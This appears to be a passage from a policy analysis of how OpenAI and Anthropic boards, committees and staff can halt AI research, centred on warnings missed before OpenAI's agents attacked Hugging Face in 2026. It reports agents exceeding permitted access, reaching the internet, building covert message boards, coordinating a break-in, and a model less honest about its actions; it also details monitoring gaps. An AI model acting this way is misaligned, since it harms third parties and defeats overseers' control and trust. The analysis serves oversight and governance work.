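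Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's oversight role. Taylor was answering a question about research, so it would be unfair to read his answer as a full account of the nonprofit's duties. But it does not address the complaint that the committee needs its own people to check research done elsewhere.

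Paragraph 13 of the memorandum already says that the PBC must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the SSC appears to have no staff, either that board has not insisted on any or OpenAI has not announced them.

The overlap between the boards is a separate problem. At the start of September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC when OpenAI made it independent, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, says that D'Angelo and Altman hold personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A director with shares in a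 supplier of computing power may lose money if training stops.

In July, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Both men's companies are OpenAI customers, which raises a question about their independence. The appointments probably still comply with the memorandum, because it requires only a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, Altman is the only manager on that board, and the board judges independence. However, this leaves the directors to decide whether they have conflicts of interest.

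Paragraph 14 required OpenAI to appoint at least one more nonprofit-only director, besides the SSC's chair, within a year. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the SSC and may attend PBC board meetings but not vote. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since only two of eleven directors now serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

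The count understates the change, because Christiano brings technical knowledge to a small committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has so far supplied little of either. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked in September for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the year's incidents, and the committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack remains unknown.

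Paragraph 17 also requires OpenAI's PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none by September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. The campaign had asked that the report cover how the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had and whether its contractual rights would survive a stock-market listing.

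### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors under this legal form are accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust with power over its board, run by five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, used mainly to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

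The trustees do not approve training runs or product launches, and their shares carry no vote on ordinary stockholder business. In a statement about Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, because to stop a training run against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to instruct the chief executive. This might work against a research programme that had looked reckless for months, but it is far too slow for an agent that has just escaped.

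Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list on Nasdaq. In November, Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company expected to go public the following week.

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors the trust elects will form a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, will control most other matters through a company they own, which will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. That share also counts in electing the directors the trust does not choose. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

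The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will in effect run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Even under the original design, as Anthropic described it in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some such provision is reasonable, because five unelected trustees could also make bad decisions. But it means the trust is weakest when founders and staff agree with each other and the trustees do not, which could well happen if the trustees wanted to stop a profitable line of research.

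OpenAI's committee can veto releases directly, but most of its members in 2025 also sat on the board of the company they oversee, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have no veto. Anthropic's directors also have more latitude than OpenAI's. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public purpose. An Anthropic director may therefore lawfully count lost revenue as a reason against a pause, which paragraph 8 forbids a director of OpenAI's PBC to do.

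### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They wrote in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They were entitled to remove him because the nonprofit controlled the whole company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

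The decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed.

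The directors had the legal authority to make the decision but needed other people's cooperation to carry it out. The nonprofit's control of the AI company would mean little if the staff left, and Microsoft's offer gave nearly all of them somewhere else to work. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little, which left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details.

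The episode's implications for a halt on safety grounds are less clear. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it nearly impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working.

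Pausing one project is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees would be less likely to resign over it, and some would probably welcome it. But if management ignored an order to pause, the directors could, as a last resort, only dismiss the managers, and doing so would expose them to the same threat from staff and investors. The 2025 memorandum gave the SSC clearer rights, but it did not reduce the company's dependence on people who can leave. A board that wants to enforce a halt would do well to explain its reasons to staff, with evidence, before the confrontation starts.

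### When directors are liable for failing to watch

So far the question has been what directors may do. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's PBC and Anthropic, also sets a minimum that they must do. The rule takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways to breach this duty:

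- the directors completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls;
- they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings, known as "red flags".

Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Few succeed, and Allen called failure of oversight possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which to win a judgment. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and carelessness is not enough. Nearly any functioning reporting system defeats a claim that the directors failed to set one up. The board also normally decides whether the company sues anyone. To sue without the board's consent, the plaintiff must plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter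 fairly, and must do so before gaining the usual right to demand evidence.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

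In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and internal safety complaints had no established route to the board. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding liability. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

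A board can leave less to managers when a risk is "mission-critical". A court may excuse directors for never discussing a minor hazard, but never discussing one that could destroy the company is evidence of bad faith. For a company that trains frontier models, controlling those models seems at least as central as preventing listeria was for an ice-cream maker.

Even so, a *Caremark* claim against OpenAI's directors would be difficult. Blue Bell and Boeing had no safety committee, whereas OpenAI has one that meets, receives briefings and has asked for delays. Even if the committee is understaffed, its existence would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system. A plaintiff would do better to argue that directors ignored red flags. After the incidents of 2026, directors can hardly claim not to know that agents may escape during research, so their response to those incidents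 could matter more than their earlier knowledge.

Another obstacle is that courts distinguish business risks from breaches of law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business and that the board's reporting had been poor. But the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any law, and managing a business risk badly did not amount to bad faith. Until recently, an AI company could have defended weak research controls in a similar way. SB 53 makes that harder, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law. A board that never checks whether the company follows its framework therefore comes closer to the kind of oversight failure that *Caremark* was meant to cover.

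In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area of responsibility. A head of safety who knowingly failed to report a serious warning could therefore be liable, as well as the board.

*Caremark* protects the public only indirectly. A suit comes after the harm, and it compensates the company rather than a business that the company's agents attacked. Shareholders may also prefer fast development over careful development until something goes wrong. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit and has no shareholders, so the attorneys general have to do most of the enforcing there.

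### What shareholders can inspect

Plaintiffs need specific facts before they can demand evidence in court, so they usually start with section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. It allows any stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, to inspect company records. The plaintiff in *Marchand* used it to obtain Blue Bell's minutes, which did not mention listeria, and that omission became central to the case. The Boeing plaintiffs received more than 600,000 pages.

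Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect corporate records in March 2025. The amended statute lists the records they can inspect, chiefly board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, recent financial statements and questionnaires on directors' independence. Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything else, such as emails, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary.

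Supporters of the change argued that inspections had become as broad and costly as a full lawsuit. Shareholders could still use the new list to expose another case like Blue Bell, because they could inspect the minutes and see that safety was never mentioned. The list would be less useful against a company whose managers knew of a danger and kept it from the board. In AI research, the evidence of that would be in chat messages, agent transcripts and incident notes, which are not on the list unless somebody gave them to the directors.

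Companies have a reason to keep proper minutes, because a court can order a company without them to hand over other records that serve the same purpose, which may include emails it would rather keep private. A board that records what it heard about safety therefore limits what a shareholder can see, but those minutes are also the first document a plaintiff will read. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, anyone who buys one can request records, subject to these limits.

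### The committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company that complies will have directors specifically responsible for the safety of its most advanced AI.

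The agreement is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. That leaves little room to settle who may sit on the committee, what managers must tell it or whether it can stop research. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, called the agreement "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that evaluators whom a company employs or hires are open to undue pressure. A committee that depends on management for its information could be too.

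The promise could still have legal consequences at signatories that are Delaware corporations. Directors can more easily argue that they had a system of oversight if a committee formally exists. But if the committee meets, it must keep minutes, and a shareholder may learn from them which warnings the directors received and chose not to act on.

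## How a warning reaches someone who can stop the work

Directors and chief executives have the authority to halt research, but the first person to see an agent misbehave is usually an engineer or researcher several levels below them. That employee has to judge how serious the behaviour is and escalate the warning, which means passing it up to someone with authority to act on it. If the person with authority orders a halt, the order then has to take effect on the computers. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff noticed warning signs more than once, but the work went on.

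### Where escalation can fail

Staff can only report what they see. Before the attack, OpenAI had software that read models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most internal coding but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not run on the evaluations behind the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

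Whoever sees the problem then has to rate its severity. Companies commonly use this rating to decide whom to alert, how fast to respond and whether to stop work. A scale designed for outages and break-ins measures lost service or stolen data. Agents that leave notes for one another cause neither at first, so the incident may be rated low even though the barriers between the agents have failed. Incidents during a hacking test are harder to rate because the model is supposed to attack something, and only a person who knows the intended target can tell that the model has chosen a different one.

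The warning may also go to the wrong team, or to nobody, if employees don't know who is responsible for an unfamiliar problem or fear the consequences of raising it. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that remaining staff were "afraid to speak". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the incident, but staff who suspect a link may still keep quiet.

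The person who decides often has reasons to let the work run. A halt immediately loses computing time and may delay a launch, while the harm from continuing is uncertain. This especially discourages on-call engineers, who will have to justify a needless halt to the research team the next morning. Managers may also be away. OpenAI's three main alerts before it discovered the attack all fell on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July). On-call staff therefore need authority in advance to halt a run, and a rule for what to do when they are unsure.

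It seems better to make stopping a run the default only for a short list of serious events, such as an agent crossing a security boundary, and to leave other alerts to the judgement of staff. Monitoring tools raise false alarms. Staff who stopped a run for every alert would lose test results that the company needs to design safeguards, and might start to ignore the alerts.

Even a clear order to halt a model can take days to carry out, because the model may be in use in many places and staff have to find them all. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations that day and had blocked new ones by 20 July. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family that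 it had missed. This took ten days, with teams from across the company working on the response.

### May: a team sees the message board

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what staff knew before the attack. In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It meant the agents in these runs to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. On 12 May an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note on an internal server that supplied software packages. Others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

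Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether it told anyone. The researchers in charge of the training could presumably have paused it, but it is unclear whether they were the team that saw the activity or ever heard about it. OpenAI does not mention any halt in response.

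Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. The word is fair if a company counts as knowing whatever one of its teams knows, but it gives little indication of whether anyone outside that team knew.

A halt in May would probably have done the most good with the least disruption. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the same server and the messages on it. This appears to be the model that later led the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to that model, and that training had reinforced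 the habit. OpenAI therefore risked teaching the next model to use the message board by leaving it in place.

### 27 June: a halt "not required"

On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The evaluation tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that its customers' models have. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

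The technical report's only sentence on the decision says that the on-call response staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The monitoring had worked and the responders had found the source, so this was a failure of judgement or of the rules they followed. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else made the final decision, perhaps the team running the evaluation. OpenAI does not say who that was, why the staff gave this advice, what the severity rating was or whether a manager later reviewed the decision.

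The on-call staff have several possible defences. They may have thought hacking was normal in a hacking test, and as far as they knew the activity may have been confined to OpenAI's own network. They may also not have realised that the agents had administrator rights, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of these only on 5 July.

Still, the responders knew enough to justify a pause. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, so a message board showed that their isolation had failed. Sharing discoveries also undermined the evaluation, because the results no longer measured what one agent could do by itself. Even someone who cared only about the test results therefore had little reason to let the run finish.

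Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible belonged to later runs and found new ways around OpenAI's controls. But a pause on 27 June would have given responders time to examine the server, which agents controlled for another eight days before anyone noticed. It might also have produced an incident file describing the message board for leaders to use the following week.

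### 4 to 7 July: repair and restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server, which stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that showed somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running less than six hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

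The repair was fast and mostly sensible. But the responders treated the event largely as a software flaw, and closing that flaw did not address the agents' tendency to look for other flaws. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. The responders of 27 June and the team in May had known about the board, but the information was lost somewhere between them and the leaders. The rebuild also cleared the board, which removed the most visible sign of what the agents had been doing.

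The restart deserved as much scrutiny as a halt. The outage had already interrupted the work, so keeping the evaluations closed for another week would have caused some delay but avoided an argument over whether to kill a running job. The incident leaders, or any executive who knew of the compromise, could presumably have insisted on this. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what evidence they saw. If they had known about the incidents in May and on 27 June, they would have had good reason to ask why agents kept escaping their limits. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

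### 8 to 20 July: the attack and its discovery

The agents soon built a second message board. Between 11 and 13 July they used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, where they gained control of parts of the company's systems and copied private code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the monitoring as inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody there decided to let it continue.

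Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The evaluations were still running when OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. If the 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards had applied to this alert, and staff had seen the page at once, they would have stopped the evaluations about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

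OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in. OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack. The two companies realised they were investigating the same event, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

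### What the executives and the SSC knew

OpenAI states that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once it had identified the scope of the activity, which means after about 20 July. The technical report does not establish whether any executive had heard of the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June or the compromise that staff found on 5 July.

It is just as unclear when the SSC learned of the incident. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that statement as new on 24 July, so the SSC was involved by then. It may have heard days earlier, but no public evidence shows that it knew anything before the attack. Its chair is entitled only to information that reaches the company's board, so the chair would have received nothing about a compromise that stayed within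 the security team.

The outside investigation could not settle these questions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the decisions made in May, on 27 June and during the repair. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the assessment did not determine when OpenAI learned of the unauthorised behaviour or review how OpenAI had investigated it.

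DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

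The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well supported. The claim that nothing changed relies on anonymous employees, and the emails appear to have concerned monitoring in general, not the message board. But OpenAI later found that these evaluations lacked monitoring. If the report is accurate, the warning reached the people who could act on it and they did not, so better alarms would not have helped.

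The same investigation found that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes final decisions. An employee who relied on that document might not have known who could act on a security warning.

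### OpenAI's explanation and the critics

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and an accompanying post. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post that they "should have". The post's wording comes closer to admitting fault, while the report's allows that staff acted reasonably on what they knew. The post also lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident.

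The technical report puts more weight on how new the problem was. In OpenAI's view, agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and recognising it can take specialists from several teams. This plausibly explains the restart in July, when the leaders lacked information that other staff had. It explains 27 June less well, because the responders had the most important fact, and it does not explain the executives' reported answer to the two employees at all.

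OpenAI's remedy is to centralise incident response. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which will have to settle:

- which behaviours staff must escalate, and what response each level of severity requires;
- how to handle warnings from both automated monitors and employees;
- which safety, security and research teams must take part;
- who may pause or terminate the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

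Unauthorised coordination between agents is on the list of possible triggers, so a sighting like the one in May should now lead to an escalation. The 30-minute rule would also have changed the decision on 27 June if the alert counted as severe. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm and would have had to pause the run.

But OpenAI was still developing the severity levels in late August and did not say which roles would hold which powers. It also aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the notice took that long and staff then used their full 30 minutes to investigate, an agent could keep running for an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, which would at least help when an engineer is asleep.

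A central team could have connected the message board in May with the alert in June and the outage in July. But it would become a single point of failure, since other teams may stop responding once it has declared an incident harmless. It also needs some independence from the executives responsible for release dates, or even a prompt warning may get the same answer that the two employees reportedly got.

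Critics blame OpenAI more directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were behaving badly and "let the evaluations continue anyway", which he called reckless. He cited METR's assessment, which had not examined what OpenAI knew. The technical report would have been better support, because it shows that some of OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and that the evaluation continued. It does not show that anyone senior chose to continue it.

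Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar objecting that OpenAI had relied on "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. His objection matters here because almost everything outsiders know about OpenAI's escalation decisions comes from the company itself.

Marcus (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. The case against the directors is weak so far, because Delaware law requires proof that they knowingly neglected their duty, and no public evidence shows that the warning emails reached them. The executives who received the emails are more exposed to liability, since Delaware courts have held that officers also have a duty of oversight. Their liability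 would depend largely on how specific the warnings were and how the executives responded.

### The three lines model

The staff who handled the warnings worked for the company whose tests they might have had to stop, and no independent body is known to have checked their judgement. Banks and many other large companies divide these roles using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Operating teams, the first line, do the work and manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, set rules for the operating teams, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

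Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed ways to apply the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody was responsible for, make existing safeguards work better and help boards oversee management. His follow-up, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2025), argues for the third line, internal audit.

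Schuett's auditors would assess whether the company's risk management, controls and governance were adequate and effective. They would not run safety tests or decide whether a model was safe. They might check whether monitoring covered every hazardous evaluation, or whether staff followed the published safety policy. They would be employees but independent of senior management, reporting directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett expects them to find practices that do not work and to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, and would coordinate with outside reviewers so that important areas did not go unchecked.

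Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last limit seems especially serious in AI. An auditor who does not understand how agents behave during training could confirm that an escalation procedure exists but fail to notice that it does not cover messages between agents. Capture is also a danger, because auditors work for the company even if they report to its board. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough. Banks have long used this arrangement and still had serious scandals, which supports his caution.

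On 27 June the first line was the team running ExploitGym and the responders who investigated the alert. They had the most detailed knowledge but the least time. A strong second line would have given them a written rule beforehand, requiring an automatic pause if agents communicated across isolated runs. It could also have reviewed the advice the next day and reversed it. The nearest thing to a second line in OpenAI's published policies is its Safety Advisory Group, but the group's formal work centres on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for them. OpenAI has not said that the group heard about the alert.

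Internal auditors work over weeks or months, so they would have been little use that day, but they could have done more in the spring. They could have compared the list of evaluations with the list of monitored systems and found that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the hacking tests. They could also have asked on-call staff what would make them stop a run and whether they thought they had permission. The two worried employees could have taken their emails to the auditors, who could have reported to the board without going through the executives.

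At OpenAI, the SSC would be a natural body to receive such reports. It appears to have no staff of its own, and auditors who could read incident files would give it a source of information other than management's briefings. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC reviewed its response to the incident, but mentions no internal audit function. Auditors could have reported the missing rule but could not have halted ExploitGym themselves. Management or the board would have had to write the rule and give the on-call engineer authority to use it.

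## How the pauses of 2026 were ordered and lifted

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their research several times, often after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. As far as the public record shows, no regulator ordered any of these halts. Neither company has named the people who made the decisions, though at OpenAI such decisions would formally fall to the chief executive or a designee.

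| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Research jobs that met new security controls | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | That run | Smaller training runs and tests, product work | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Presumably, work on less capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
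| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of this version | Further training from the same base model | Permanent for this version |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cyber evaluations, later also riskier training environments | Lower-risk training | Less than six weeks for evaluations; several weeks or more for training |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of initial training | Releases of some other models | At least six weeks, November to January |
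| Anthropic, each new frontier model | Its use in research to make later models more capable | Its use in safety and security research | 14 days |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI first stopped the work with the most direct route to the outside world. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using frontier models on its research computers in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

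OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra. An Associated Press story on Boston 25 News dates OpenAI's first halt to July, so the two-week pause had probably ended before the company announced it on 18 August. A White House official said OpenAI had earlier voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

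OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it wanted stronger security around the run and more evidence from smaller experiments that its models behaved as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

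OpenAI has described the controls it added but not what results a run needed in order to pass. It did publish one test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' models have, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions, and more training can change a model's behaviour.

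### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced its wider pause on 25 September. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI paused after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, which made the pause look like a response to that incident.

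OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune put the pause at 11 days, so it seems to have begun around 20 September, several days before the announcement. OpenAI judged for itself whether it was confident enough, and restarted before METR and Redwood Research had verified its repairs.

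In a separate decision on 28 September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

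Sam Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, and in one sense it was, because companies often drop products that test badly. OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base, so it blocked a release but did not end the research. Still, the decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can work, because test results were enough to stop the launch without a break-in at an outside company to prompt it.

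### Anthropic's breaches and what it stopped

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts of its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic saw signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet and stopped all such evaluations the same day. It did not establish exactly what had happened until the next day. In June, OpenAI's responders had let an evaluation continue although they knew more than Anthropic did when it stopped its own.

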